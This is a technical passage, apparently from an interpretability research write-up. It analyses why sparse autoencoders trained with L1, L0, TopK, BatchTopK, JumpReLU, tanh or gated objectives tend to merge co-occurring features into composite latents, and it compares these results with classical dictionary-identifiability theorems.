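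L1 and L0 differ much more when the strengths vary. The average L1 penalty becomes $1 - 0.5p$ on the axes and $0.943 - 0.236p$ on the diagonals, so L1 favours the diagonals when $p$ is below about 0.22. Almost every pair activates two latents in both arrangements, so the L0 penalty is the same for both at $p = 0$ and favours the axes as soon as any feature appears alone. A positive L0 weight changes this only slightly. At $\lambda_0 = 0.01$, the diagonals have the lower loss when $p$ is below about 0.05, because one diagonal latent approximates pairs of nearly equal strength closely enough.

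These switch points, which count only inputs with at least one feature, require very common features if each pair supplies a feature independently of the other. With fixed strengths, each pair must supply a feature on more than 59% of all inputs before L1 favours the diagonals, and on more than 67% before L0 does. With varying strengths, the L1 figure rises to 88%. Under superposition, most features should be far rarer, so chance co-occurrence alone would not make an autoencoder replace separate latents with composites, though a strong correlation could.

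Under L1, spare latents remove this protection. With eight latents, four on the axes and four on the diagonals, features that fire alone keep their low penalty and the penalty for each pair falls by $0.586b$, so L1 favours adding the diagonals at any $p$ below 1.

### A composite that takes a rare feature's latent

A composite can also displace a feature outside the pair. In Till's three-latent example, features 1 and 2 each have their own latent, and the third latent can represent either a composite of the two or a rare third feature.

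Assume that all three features are perpendicular, so that the third feature's error simply adds to the rest. Let it be present with probability $P_3$ and strength $g$, and let $P_{12}$ be the probability that features 1 and 2 are both present, in fixed proportion. Without a latent, the third feature adds an error of $g^2$ whenever it is present. With one, it adds $\lambda_0$ under L0. The composite removes one active latent from each pair, so L0 favours it when

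$$P_3\,(g^2 - \lambda_0) < P_{12}\,\lambda_0$$

Under L1 with weight $\lambda_1$, a latent for the third feature brings its loss down to $\lambda_1 g - \lambda_1^2/4$, including shrinkage. The increase from dropping that latent is therefore $(g - \lambda_1/2)^2$, and L1 favours the composite when

$$P_3\left(g - \frac{\lambda_1}{2}\right)^2 < P_{12}\left[\lambda_1\left(a + b - \sqrt{a^2+b^2}\right) - \frac{\lambda_1^2}{4}\right]$$

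Both conditions apply only if the third feature is strong enough to activate a latent in the first place.

To compare the two thresholds, we need to match the penalty weights. A lone feature activates its latent under L1 if the feature's strength is above $\lambda_1/2$, and under L0 if it is above $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$. Setting these cutoffs equal makes the same latents fire in a separate dictionary of perpendicular features, so the two autoencoders start with the same average L0. For example, a cutoff of 0.1 requires $\lambda_1 = 0.2$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.01$.

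With all strengths equal to 1, L1 then drops the third feature if it is less than 13% as common as the pair, and L0 drops it if it is less than 1% as common. For a pair present on 5% of inputs, these thresholds are about 1 in 150 inputs for L1 and 1 in 2,000 for L0. If the pair's strengths instead vary independently and uniformly, the thresholds fall to about 4% of the pair's frequency under L1 and 0.2% under L0.

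So merging a pair of features in fixed proportion saves a larger percentage of the penalty under L0, but L1 makes it far more worthwhile to sacrifice another feature for that saving. With weights that switch off latents at 0.1, a feature of strength 1 adds about 0.2 to the loss under L1 but only 0.01 under L0. This result depends on how the weights are matched. If no features are faint enough to fall near the cutoff, a wide range of weights gives the same average L0, and an L0 weight of 0.1 would raise the L0 figure to 11%.

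Till doubted that any L1 weight could avoid composites and still give sparse explanations. The calculation for the third feature is more favorable, since the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to the weight, and a low enough weight will always keep a given feature. But a low weight does not help when there are spare latents, because the composite then displaces nothing and lowers the L1 term at any positive weight.

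### Absorption needs no extra latent

In absorption, the specific feature's own latent becomes the composite. The specific feature never appears alone, so it doesn't need a second latent, and merging leaves as many latents for other features as before.

Varying strengths limit how much of the general feature the specific latent can absorb. Let the specific feature have strength 1 and the general feature a strength $a$ between 0.5 and 1.5. A specific latent with a direction proportional to $u_2 + \delta u_1$ adds $\delta$ of the general feature every time it fires, and the general feature's latent supplies the remaining $a - \delta$. A latent can't have a negative activation, so exact reconstruction requires $\delta$ to be at most 0.5. The L1 penalty when both features are present is

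$$a - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

At $\delta = 0.5$ this is $a + 0.618$, compared with $a + 1$ for separate latents. The reduction of 0.382 is 19% of the average. L1 therefore rewards partial absorption up to the smallest proportion in which the features occur, and somewhat beyond it if some error is acceptable.

L0 barely rewards the same change. The general feature's latent still fires whenever $a$ is above 0.5, so the count remains 2. It falls to 1 only when $a$ is so close to $\delta$ that the remainder is too small to justify a second latent. A larger $\delta$ would bring the composite closer to the typical proportion, but would add too much of the general feature when that feature is weak. An autoencoder trained with an L0 penalty should absorb a general feature most readily when its strength is nearly proportional to the specific feature's.

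### What a one-layer encoder can compute

These calculations assume that each input receives its best set of activations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of finding them. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input, while a sparse autoencoder uses one trained encoder to predict the activations in a single step. That encoder may be unable to produce the best activations for a merged dictionary.

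Some of those values are easy to compute. When $c$ carries part of the input, the first feature's latent should activate at $a - b$ if that is positive and stay off otherwise. Encoder weights of $u_1 - u_2$ with a bias of zero do this. The negative weight on $u_2$ provides the inhibition that Till's arrangement relies on.

No single ReLU latent can compute the composite's activation, which should be $\sqrt{2}$ times the smaller of $a$ and $b$. Suppose the latent is off when either feature appears alone at strength 2. The input with both features at strength 1 is the midpoint of those two inputs, so the latent's value there before the ReLU is the average of its values at the two ends. Neither of those values is positive, so the average can't be positive, and the latent must also be off when both features appear at strength 1.

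Till's arrangement works when strengths are fixed because a lone feature then never reaches strength 2. In general, if lone features can reach strength $M$, a composite that stays off for all of them can fire only on pairs with $a + b > M$. For independent strengths between 0 and 1, that excludes half the pairs.

Exact reconstruction is even more restrictive. Suppose the inputs fill the whole range from 0 to 1 in both strengths, and the three latents have directions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $c$. The first latent's activation plus $1/\sqrt{2}$ times the composite's must then equal $a$, the strength of the first feature, everywhere. A ReLU can bend its output upwards but never downwards, and two upward bends can't cancel, so neither activation can bend. The composite must also be zero whenever a feature fires alone, and a function without bends that is zero along both axes is zero for every pair too.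 A one-layer encoder with these directions and no constant offset therefore can't get any of the $0.586b$ saving without some reconstruction error. It may still use the composite on strong pairs if that lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error.

This limit does not apply to every merged dictionary. In the four-latent example, a diagonal latent only has to measure how far the input extends along its own diagonal. A ReLU does this exactly, so the encoder can fully realize the L1 preference below $p = 0.22$. A ReLU can also compute the activations in partial absorption exactly, because both are weighted sums that never go negative. The specific latent's activation is proportional to the specific feature's strength $b$, and the general latent's is $a - \delta b$.

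A tied encoder rules out the versions that depend on inhibition. With $u_1$ as its encoder weights, the first feature's latent reads $a$ whether or not a perpendicular second feature is present, so it can't switch off when a composite fires in its place or make the $a - \delta b$ correction. The diagonal dictionary still works with a tied encoder, because its latents read along their own directions.

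Tying the encoder to the decoder also does no harm when the dictionary is correct and the features are perpendicular. *Sparse but Wrong* builds an ideal autoencoder for its synthetic data with a tied encoder and zero biases.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute most of sparse autoencoders' failure to recover features to the learned dictionary directions, so the encoder is probably not the main obstacle. They kept the learned dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a solver that works on each input separately, and recovery of the true activations on new combinations of features remained poor. With the true dictionary, the same solver recovered them almost perfectly at every scale tested.

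### When the true features are an optimum

Mathematicians studied how to recover such directions well before language models had sparse autoencoders. Their theorems address two questions, the easier of which is whether an input has only one sparsest explanation when the dictionary is known. Donoho and Elad (2003) studied this question for dictionaries with overlapping directions in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. In the version of the result that Barin-Pacela and colleagues give, an explanation with $k$ active latents is the only one with $k$ or fewer if every set of $2k$ or fewer directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

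A composite breaks this condition for $k = 2$, because the three vectors $u_1$, $u_2$ and $c$ are linearly dependent. An input with both features then has several two-latent codes, which is why L0 stayed at 2 when the composite reconstructed part of the input. The condition concerns codes in a given dictionary, so we can't use it to predict whether training would add $c$.

Recovering the dictionary itself is harder. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) compared dictionaries by the lowest total L1 penalty at which each reconstructs the data exactly, with every direction held at length 1. They asked when the true dictionary is a local minimum, meaning that no small change to it lowers the penalty. They set aside the equivalent L0 criterion because it is computationally very hard and unstable under noise.

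Their theorem assumes as many features as dimensions. Each feature is present independently with probability $q$, and its coefficient comes from a Gaussian centred on zero, so it is negative as often as positive. The true dictionary is then very likely to be a local minimum if its directions overlap so little that each one's squared cosines with all the others add up to less than $(1-q)^2$, with a small allowance for finite data. The number of samples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

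*Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) gives a sufficient and almost necessary condition under the same model. If only two directions overlap, with cosine similarity $r$, the true dictionary is a local minimum when $|r| < 1-q$ and is not one when $|r| > 1-q$. Perpendicular features meet this condition unless they are always present. The earlier theorem limited the total number of features. For more general overlaps, this result instead limits the number present per input, which fits superposition much better.

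These results look more favourable than the calculations above, largely because of the signs of the coefficients. When coefficients are positive and negative equally often, tilting a direction towards a second feature helps on half the inputs that contain both features and hurts equally on the other half. An autoencoder's latents are never negative, and in the merging examples both features always contribute positively, so losses don't cancel the gains from tilting.

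*Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) allows coefficients that are always positive. For two perpendicular features, its condition is that each feature's total strength on inputs where the other is absent exceeds its total strength on inputs where the other is present. At fixed strengths, the probabilities that each feature appears without the other, $P_1$ and $P_2$, must both be larger than the probability that they appear together, $P_{12}$. If the specific feature never appears without the general one, the condition fails no matter how rare the specific feature is, so even a learner that starts from the true features would move towards absorption.

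Wang and colleagues also consider inputs with more features, where exactly $s$ of $K$ features are present, chosen at random, with positive strengths. For perpendicular directions, their sufficient condition becomes $s < (K+1)/2$, so random co-occurrence is harmless until about half of all features are present. Features whose directions overlap positively tolerate more co-occurrence than perpendicular ones, up to a point. This agrees with the fixed-proportion result that merging two features saves less L1 when their directions are closer.

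A local minimum may still have a higher penalty than some distant dictionary. Wang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features, each present on 67% of inputs. When both are present, their strengths are nearly equal in size, so these inputs cluster around the diagonals. The true dictionary is a local minimum, but another dictionary has a lower L1 penalty. Of the inputs with at least one feature, 50% contain only one. By the four-latent calculation, L1 favours the diagonals whenever that share is below about 52%, given this distribution of strengths.

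They also prove that if the true dictionary satisfies their condition, it is the only "sharp" local minimum. Near a sharp minimum, the loss rises in proportion to the distance from it, like the point of a V, whereas near a smooth minimum the loss is almost flat at first. In the four-latent example with varying strengths, the axes are a sharp minimum for every $p$ above zero, even below 0.22, where the diagonals have a lower L1 penalty. In principle, a researcher could therefore identify the true features by the shape of the loss around them, even when a wrong dictionary has a lower loss.

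L0 has a stronger guarantee for the same Gaussian model. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem by Spielman and colleagues that the true dictionary has the lowest L0 penalty of all dictionaries, not just nearby ones. The four-latent example shows how much this depends on varying strengths. L0 favoured the axes at every $p$ above zero when strengths were drawn from a continuous range, but it favoured the diagonals for $p$ below 0.5 when all strengths were fixed at 1.

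Two assumptions of the L1 theorems fail for autoencoders even when the data are ideal. One is that reconstruction is exact and coefficients may be negative. Suppose the first latent's direction tilts towards $u_2$ by a small angle $\varphi$. When the first feature appears alone, exact reconstruction requires a coefficient of about $-\varphi a$ on the second latent, which raises the L1 penalty in proportion to $\varphi$. This rise makes the minimum sharp. An autoencoder can't supply the negative coefficient, so it leaves an error of about $\varphi^2 a^2$ instead, which is far smaller for small angles. On inputs with both features, the tilt still lowers the second latent's activation by about $\varphi a$. A small tilt therefore always pays under L1, and for small weights the best angle is about

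$$\varphi \approx \frac{\lambda_1 P_{12}}{2\,a\,P_1}$$

With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, strengths of 1, and a first feature that appears alone as often as with the second, the angle is 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. It grows as the first feature appears alone less often.

A trained constant offset changes when one feature's latent tilts towards another feature. Shrinkage from the L1 penalty leaves part of the second feature missing whenever that feature is present, and the offset adds back an average amount on every input. The remaining error is positive when the second feature is present and negative when it is absent, so the first latent tilts towards the second feature only if the two co-occur more often than chance, and tilts away if they co-occur less often. An L0 penalty causes no shrinkage and leaves no such error, so tilting a correct dictionary brings no benefit as long as every present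 feature is strong enough to activate its latent.

The other assumption is about dictionary size. Superposition involves more features than dimensions, a case Gribonval and Schnass left open. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the local result to these overcomplete dictionaries. But the theorems still compare the true dictionary only with others of the same size, and a large autoencoder may have more latents than the network has features. If any two features co-occur, the true features plus one unused latent are not a minimum under L1, because turning the unused latent into the pair's composite immediately lowers the penalty, provided the encoder can compute the composite's activation.

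## How TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and gated autoencoders change the incentive

The calculations so far are for a ReLU encoder and a loss with an L1 or L0 penalty. Newer designs change one or both. TopK and BatchTopK drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents instead. JumpReLU penalizes the number of active latents and gives each latent its own threshold. Gated autoencoders keep an L1 penalty but apply it to only part of the encoder.

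We can test each design on the same pair of perpendicular features, both of strength 1. Merging them lowers an L1 penalty by 29% and an L0 penalty by 50%.

### TopK

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The training loss is the reconstruction error alone:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W(x - b)\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

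Without an L1 penalty there is no shrinkage, and the researcher sets L0 directly instead of searching for a penalty weight that produces it.

The loss doesn't penalize active latents up to the limit, so merging lowers the loss only if the limit forces the autoencoder to leave something out. Suppose an input contains the test pair and a third perpendicular feature of strength 0.6.

- With $k = 3$, separate latents reconstruct the input exactly, so merging saves nothing.
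- With $k = 2$, the separate dictionary leaves out the third feature, at an error of 0.36. A composite for the pair frees a place for that feature, which saves the whole 0.36.
- With $k = 1$, the separate dictionary keeps one member of the pair and has an error of 1.36. The composite has an error of 0.36, a saving of 1.

An L0 penalty would fall by its weight $\lambda_0$ in each of these cases. *Priors in Time* (2025) treats TopK as a penalty with a different weight for every input. For perpendicular features, an L0 penalty keeps a feature if its squared strength is above $\lambda_0$, so it selects the same latents as TopK when $\lambda_0$ lies between the squared strengths of the weakest feature TopK keeps and the strongest one it leaves out. On inputs with $k$ or fewer features, TopK's implicit weight can be zero.

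When $k$ is tight, the implicit weight can be very large, which makes even rough composites worthwhile. If an input has only two features and $k = 1$, the composite beats keeping only the stronger feature whenever that feature is less than 2.41 times as strong as the other, as in the earlier comparison. If the strengths are independent and uniform, this is true of 59% of pairs, compared with about a quarter under an L0 penalty of 0.01.

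Jin and colleagues applied their lemma on absorption to TopK as well as L1, but TopK doesn't penalize the number of active latents. Lowering that number helps only if the autoencoder can use the freed slot to represent something it would otherwise have left out.

A large enough $k$ removes the reward for merging, but it doesn't reward learning the correct dictionary. With $k = 2$, latents along $u_1 - 0.2u_2$ and $u_2 - 0.2u_1$ can reconstruct every combination of the two features exactly, including each feature alone. A lone feature then activates two latents. An L1 or L0 penalty would discourage this, but TopK does not. Trained autoencoders do use the extra latents that $k$ allows. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, inputs contained fewer than two features on average, yet an autoencoder with $k = 13$ activated 12.9 latents per input.

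TopK training also needs a second loss term for latents that have stopped firing, since a latent that is never in the top $k$ receives no gradient. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes this term as training a set of these dead latents, usually 512, to reconstruct the remaining error. If the dictionary is otherwise correct, that error consists of features left out of the top $k$, so the term doesn't in itself favour composites.

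### Two features and one active latent

*Sparse but Wrong* proves that a tight limit rewards merging in the smallest possible case, which has two perpendicular features and two latents. The encoder is tied to the decoder and has no biases, and only the latent with the larger activation may fire. In the paper's numerical example, both features have strength 1. The first appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear together on another 40%, and the second never appears alone ($P_1 = P_{12} = 0.4$, $P_2 = 0$).

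Separate latents reconstruct the first feature perfectly when it is alone but lose one feature from every pair, so their expected error is 0.4. The proof keeps the second latent at $u_2$ and mixes some of $u_2$ into the first:

$$l_1 = \frac{\alpha u_1 + (1-\alpha) u_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the first latent is correct, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it is an equal mixture. While the first latent is the one that fires on pairs, the expected error is

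$$\frac{0.4(1-\alpha)^2 + 0.4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

The first term in the numerator is the error when the first feature appears alone, which grows as the latent tilts away from that feature. The second is the error on pairs, which falls to zero when the latent mixes the two features equally. The paper evaluates the formula at $\alpha = 0.6$ and gets 0.154. The minimum is 0.153 at $\alpha = 0.618$, where the latent points 32 degrees away from the first feature.

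Two latents can do better than the mixed solution, in which the first latent fires on every input that contains a feature and the second never fires because its feature never appears alone. If the second latent moves to $(u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the first stays at $u_1$, the error drops to 0. When the first feature appears alone, it would activate the first latent at 1 and the composite at 0.707, so the first latent is selected. When both features appear, the composite is selected because its activation would be 1.414, compared with 1 for the first latent. The result is complete absorption, with a correct latent for the general feature and a composite in place of the specific one.

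So the theorem's conclusion holds, but its example mixes the wrong latent. When both features have unit strength, the best solution mixes the latent of whichever feature appears alone less often. If each feature appears alone on 30% of inputs and the pair on another 30%, mixing either latent reduces the expected error from 0.3 to 0.115. The mixed latent is then 32 degrees from its feature's direction, while the other matches its feature exactly.

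### Why the separate dictionary is not a local minimum

A second theorem in *Sparse but Wrong* covers any number of perpendicular features, with one latent for each and TopK selection. It requires only that, on some inputs, latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present and misses the cut. The proof tilts latent $i$ slightly, to a direction proportional to $u_i + \varepsilon u_j$, and adds up the effect on four kinds of input. With $m_i$ and $m_j$ for the two strengths:

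- If latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ misses the cut, the tilted latent recovers a little of the missing feature. The error changes by about $-2\varepsilon m_i m_j$.
- If both latents fire, the tilt adds some of feature $j$ that latent $j$ already supplies, and the error is about $\varepsilon^2(m_i^2 + m_j^2)$.
- If latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is absent, the error is about $\varepsilon^2 m_i^2$.
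- If latent $i$ doesn't fire, nothing changes.

The gain is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the losses are proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the expected error, however rarely feature $j$ is left unselected. The separate dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent moves away from it.

The size of the tilt depends on how often each case occurs. Suppose strengths are close to 1 and latent $i$ fires in three cases: feature $j$ is present but misses the cut (1% of inputs), both latents fire (4%), and feature $j$ is absent (10%). The best tilt is then about $0.01/(2 \times 0.04 + 0.10) = 0.056$ radians, or 3 degrees. This is about the same as the tilt under L1 in the earlier example, but here it comes from the inputs where feature $j$ misses the cut, whereas an L1 penalty rewards tilting even when every feature has an active latent.

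The proof assumes that no two latents have the same activation. This fails on inputs with fewer than $k$ features, where all the inactive latents are at zero and a slightly tilted one can take one of the unused top-$k$ places. The resulting error is again proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so the conclusion still holds. It also holds for untied encoders, because they can make the same change as tied ones.

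The paper describes the theorem as applying when L0 is below the true L0, but for TopK the theorem only requires that some input has more than $k$ features. That happens even if $k$ equals the average number of features per input. With five independent features, each present on 40% of inputs, the true L0 is 2, but 32% of inputs contain three or more features. TopK with $k = 2$ must drop at least one feature from each of those inputs.

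The proof explains the direction of the tilt less well. Strengths are positive, so $m_i m_j$ is always positive, and the theorem can only predict a tilt towards the missing feature. Yet the paper says that anti-correlated features should make $\varepsilon$ negative, which matches the negative mixing in its trained autoencoders. A trained constant offset, which the proof leaves out, would explain the difference. As under L1, the offset adds back the average missing amount, so latent $i$ tilts away from a feature whose missing amount is below average when latent $i$ fires.

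### BatchTopK

BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of $n$ inputs. Bussmann and colleagues keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across it and set the rest to zero. The loss is the same as for TopK. One input may activate many latents and another very few, as long as the average is $k$. On the small language model GPT-2, the number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80.

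BatchTopK shares places across the inputs in a batch, so merging features on one input can reduce the error on another. Suppose one input contains the test pair and a second contains perpendicular features of strengths 1, 0.9 and 0.8, with $k = 2$. Under TopK, the first input fits within its limit and the second loses its weakest feature, at an error of 0.64. Merging the pair doesn't help, because the place it frees can't be used for the second input. BatchTopK has four places for the five features and drops the same one. If a composite represents the pair, the freed place goes to the feature of strength 0.8 and the error falls to 0.

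*Priors in Time* treats BatchTopK as applying one penalty weight to the whole batch. If $\theta$ is the smallest activation that survives in a large batch, that weight is about $\theta^2$, since the strongest excluded feature has a strength just below $\theta$. Merging a strong pair therefore reduces the penalty by about $\theta^2$, much as it would reduce an L0 penalty by $\lambda_0$. Unlike $\lambda_0$, $\theta$ adjusts during training to keep the average number of active latents at $k$. If $k$ is too low, strong features are excluded, $\theta$ is high, and each merger reduces the penalty more.

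A composite can also reduce error when neither feature would be kept alone. With a threshold of $\theta = 0.5$, two features of strength 0.4 are both dropped, for a combined error of 0.32. A composite of the two activates at 0.566 and is kept. It displaces an activation near 0.5 elsewhere in the batch, which adds an error of about 0.25, so total error falls by about 0.07.

BatchTopK removes most of the problem with inputs that have more features than average. With the five independent features above and $k = 2$, it keeps 1,000 activations in a batch of 500 inputs, which contains 1,000 features on average, with a standard deviation of about 24. Roughly half the batches still have slightly too many features, but only the faintest few are dropped. The shared cutoff also helps explain why uncorrelated features didn't mix in *Sparse but Wrong*. Feature $j$ is dropped when it is too faint for the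 batch's cutoff, whether or not feature $i$ is present. Under TopK, a strong feature $i$ can push feature $j$ out of the top $k$, so the latents can mix the two features even if they are independent.

TopK and BatchTopK select latents by activation, so the length of the decoder directions matters even without an L1 penalty. A latent with a shorter direction needs a larger activation to contribute the same amount, which would make it more likely to be selected. *Sparse but Wrong* prevents this by fixing the directions at length 1 in its BatchTopK autoencoders.

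After training, Bussmann and colleagues stop selecting activations across the batch and use a fixed threshold instead. They set it to the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the other inputs in a batch no longer affect which latents are active on a given input. The same threshold applies to every latent, composite or not.

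### JumpReLU

A JumpReLU latent has a threshold of its own. Let $\pi_i(x)$ be the value that the encoder computes for latent $i$ before deciding whether it fires. If $\pi_i(x)$ is above the threshold $\theta_i$, the latent activates at exactly that value, and otherwise it stays off. In the version by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the loss is the squared error plus an L0 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_0 \sum_i H\bigl(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i\bigr)$$

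Here $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so the sum is the number of active latents. Merging the test pair lowers the penalty by $\lambda_0$, as in the earlier L0 calculations.

JumpReLU's threshold makes it easier for an encoder to use a composite. Suppose a composite for the test pair must stay off when either feature appears alone at strength 1. A ReLU latent can do this with weights of 1.414 on both features and a bias of −1.414, which gives 1.414 for the pair and 0 for a lone feature. But these weights are twice as large as they should be for measuring strength, so if both strengths rise to 1.1, the latent activates at 1.697 instead of the correct 1.556. A JumpReLU latent can use weights of 0.707, no bias and a threshold of 1. A lone feature gives 0.707 and stays below the threshold, while the pair at strength 1.1 gives the correct 1.556.

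A threshold also helps the individual latents stay off when the composite fires. With encoder weights $u_1 - u_2$, the first feature's latent computes $a - b$, which is 0.1 when the feature strengths are $a = 1$ and $b = 0.9$. A ReLU latent fires at 0.1, so the number of active latents stays at 2. With a threshold slightly above 0.1, the latent stays off and only the composite represents the pair.

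The earlier midpoint limit still applies, because it concerns the value of $\pi_i$ before any threshold. A composite that stays off for lone features up to strength $M$ can fire only on pairs with $a + b > M$.

To train the thresholds, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a substitute gradient, the slope of the average loss:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\bigr] - \lambda_0\Bigr)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

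Raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off on inputs that were just above it. This lowers the penalty by $\lambda_0$ for each of those inputs, and the first term is the average increase in their reconstruction error. The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of inputs at the threshold. Training estimates the slope from inputs with $\pi_i$ in a narrow window around the threshold. A narrower window reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier. The paper uses a width of 0.001 for data with a mean squared value of 1.

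For a perpendicular feature with its own latent, the first term equals $\theta_i^2$, because inputs just below the threshold are missing a contribution of length $\theta_i$, while inputs just above it have no error and are about equally common. The threshold therefore settles at $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$, the same cutoff we get by comparing the losses directly.

The L0 term provides a gradient only to the thresholds. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, the encoder weights and decoder directions train only to reconstruct the input. If separate latents already reconstruct the test pair exactly, nothing moves their directions towards merging, even though the merged dictionary has a lower loss. Only features below their thresholds can push the directions towards merging, by the same mechanism as in the TopK theorem. With a threshold of 0.1, a missing feature has a strength of at most 0.1, so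 the error changes by at most $0.2\varepsilon$ for a latent at strength 1, compared with $2\varepsilon$ when TopK leaves out a feature of strength 1.

### Anthropic's tanh penalty

*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a practitioner's post, suspects that people rarely use the original JumpReLU design because of problems with training it, and notes that BatchTopK is much easier to train. The post recommends a variant that Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, developed at Anthropic. It keeps the thresholds but changes the penalty, which *Sparse but Wrong* gives as

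$$S(f) = \sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\, f_i \lVert d_i \rVert\bigr)$$

The tanh function is roughly linear near zero and levels off at 1, so weakly active latents add to the penalty in proportion to their activation, as under L1, while strongly active latents each add about 1, as under L0. The constant $c$ sets where this change happens. *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*, by Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues, proposed the penalty as a remedy for shrinkage, and Anthropic later reported that it improved the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error.

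For two perpendicular features of equal strength $s$ and a unit-norm decoder, merging them lowers the penalty from $2\tanh(cs)$ to $\tanh(\sqrt{2}\,cs)$. The table uses $c = 4$, the value *Sparse but Wrong* uses in its language-model experiments.

| Strength of each feature | Penalty, separate | Penalty, merged | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.199 | 0.140 | 30% |
| 0.125 | 0.924 | 0.609 | 34% |
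| 0.25 | 1.523 | 0.888 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.928 | 0.993 | 48% |
| 1 | 1.999 | 1.000 | 50% |

The saving rises from about the L1 figure to the L0 figure as the features get stronger. For an uneven pair with strengths 1 and 0.1, merging saves 28%, compared with 9% under L1 and 50% under L0. The saving depends on the scale of the data, because halving every activation has the same effect as halving $c$ and moves the penalty closer to L1.

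The gradient follows the opposite pattern. The unweighted penalty has a slope of 3.4 at an activation of 0.1 but only 0.005 at an activation of 1. Merging two strong features completely would halve their penalty, but shifting a little of one into the other's latent hardly changes it. A small shift reduces the penalty much more when the latents are faint. In this variant, the penalty's gradient also reaches the encoder weights, unlike that of the L0 term in the original design.

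### Gated autoencoders

A gated autoencoder uses one calculation to decide whether a latent fires and another to set its strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write the activation as

$$\tilde{f}(x) = \mathbb{1}\bigl[\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) > 0\bigr] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b) + b_{\text{mag}}\bigr)$$

The gate $\pi_{\text{gate}}(x)$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. The first factor is 1 where the gate is positive and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies each latent's two values together. The two calculations share encoder directions but can have different scales and biases.

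The step from 0 to 1 blocks gradients, so the reconstruction error alone can't train the gate. The loss therefore has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}(\tilde{f}) \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\pi_{\text{gate},i}(x)\bigr) \;+\; \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}})) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate values. The third is the error in reconstructing the input from those same gate values through a frozen copy of the decoder, which keeps the gate from closing just to lower its penalty. Because the copy is frozen, this term can change the gate but not the decoder.

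The second and third terms together are the L1 loss of an ordinary autoencoder. For the test pair with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, this loss is 0.195 for separate latents and 0.139 for a composite, as calculated earlier. The gate values are too low by $\lambda_1/2$, but the magnitude calculation isn't penalized and can restore the full strength, which makes the first term zero.

Gating removes shrinkage from the reconstruction, but merging still lowers the loss by 29% because the L1 penalty on the gate still depends on activation strength. In experiments on a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that gated autoencoders produced reconstructions of about the right length. That result is about shrinkage, so it isn't evidence against merging.

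The shared encoder directions also make a gated latent equivalent to a JumpReLU latent. For a correct latent in this example, the threshold is $\lambda_1/2$, or 0.05. A composite latent in a gated autoencoder can therefore stay inactive when only one of its features is present and still activate at the correct strength when both are, as in JumpReLU, even though the gated autoencoder uses an L1 penalty.

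The frozen decoder weakens the push towards merging. Only the first loss term can move the decoder, and that term is already zero when the latents are separate and the features are strong enough to open their gates. The decoder can therefore stay at the correct directions, even though a merged dictionary would have a lower total loss. Under an ordinary L1 penalty it would move away from them, because shrinkage always leaves some error. But if a spare latent already points along the composite direction, a gated autoencoder can immediately lower its gate penalty by using that latent.

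Two experiments on the one-layer model fit this account. Unfreezing the decoder in the third term made the results worse. Correcting only the activation strengths of an ordinary L1 autoencoder, while keeping its directions, produced only a small part of the improvement from gating. Most of the benefit seems to come from better directions, as expected if the L1 penalty distorts the dictionary as well as shrinking activations. Neither experiment measured merging, though, and the directions could have improved for other reasons.

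### How the penalty reaches the decoder

With an untied encoder and a unit-norm decoder, sparsity penalties do not directly change the decoder directions. An L1 penalty depends only on the activations, so its gradient changes the encoder. Penalties that multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector also change that length, but not the vector's direction. Only the reconstruction error changes the direction, moving it towards whatever the reconstruction is missing when the latent fires.

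Under L1 with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the encoder lowers both activations for the test pair to 0.95. This leaves an error of 0.05 along each feature, so each latent's direction moves towards the other latent's feature. The encoder can then lower the activations again, and the process repeats until the error on features that occur alone balances it. A tanh penalty with the same weight leaves an error of only about 0.0003 per feature, because its slope is very small at full strength.

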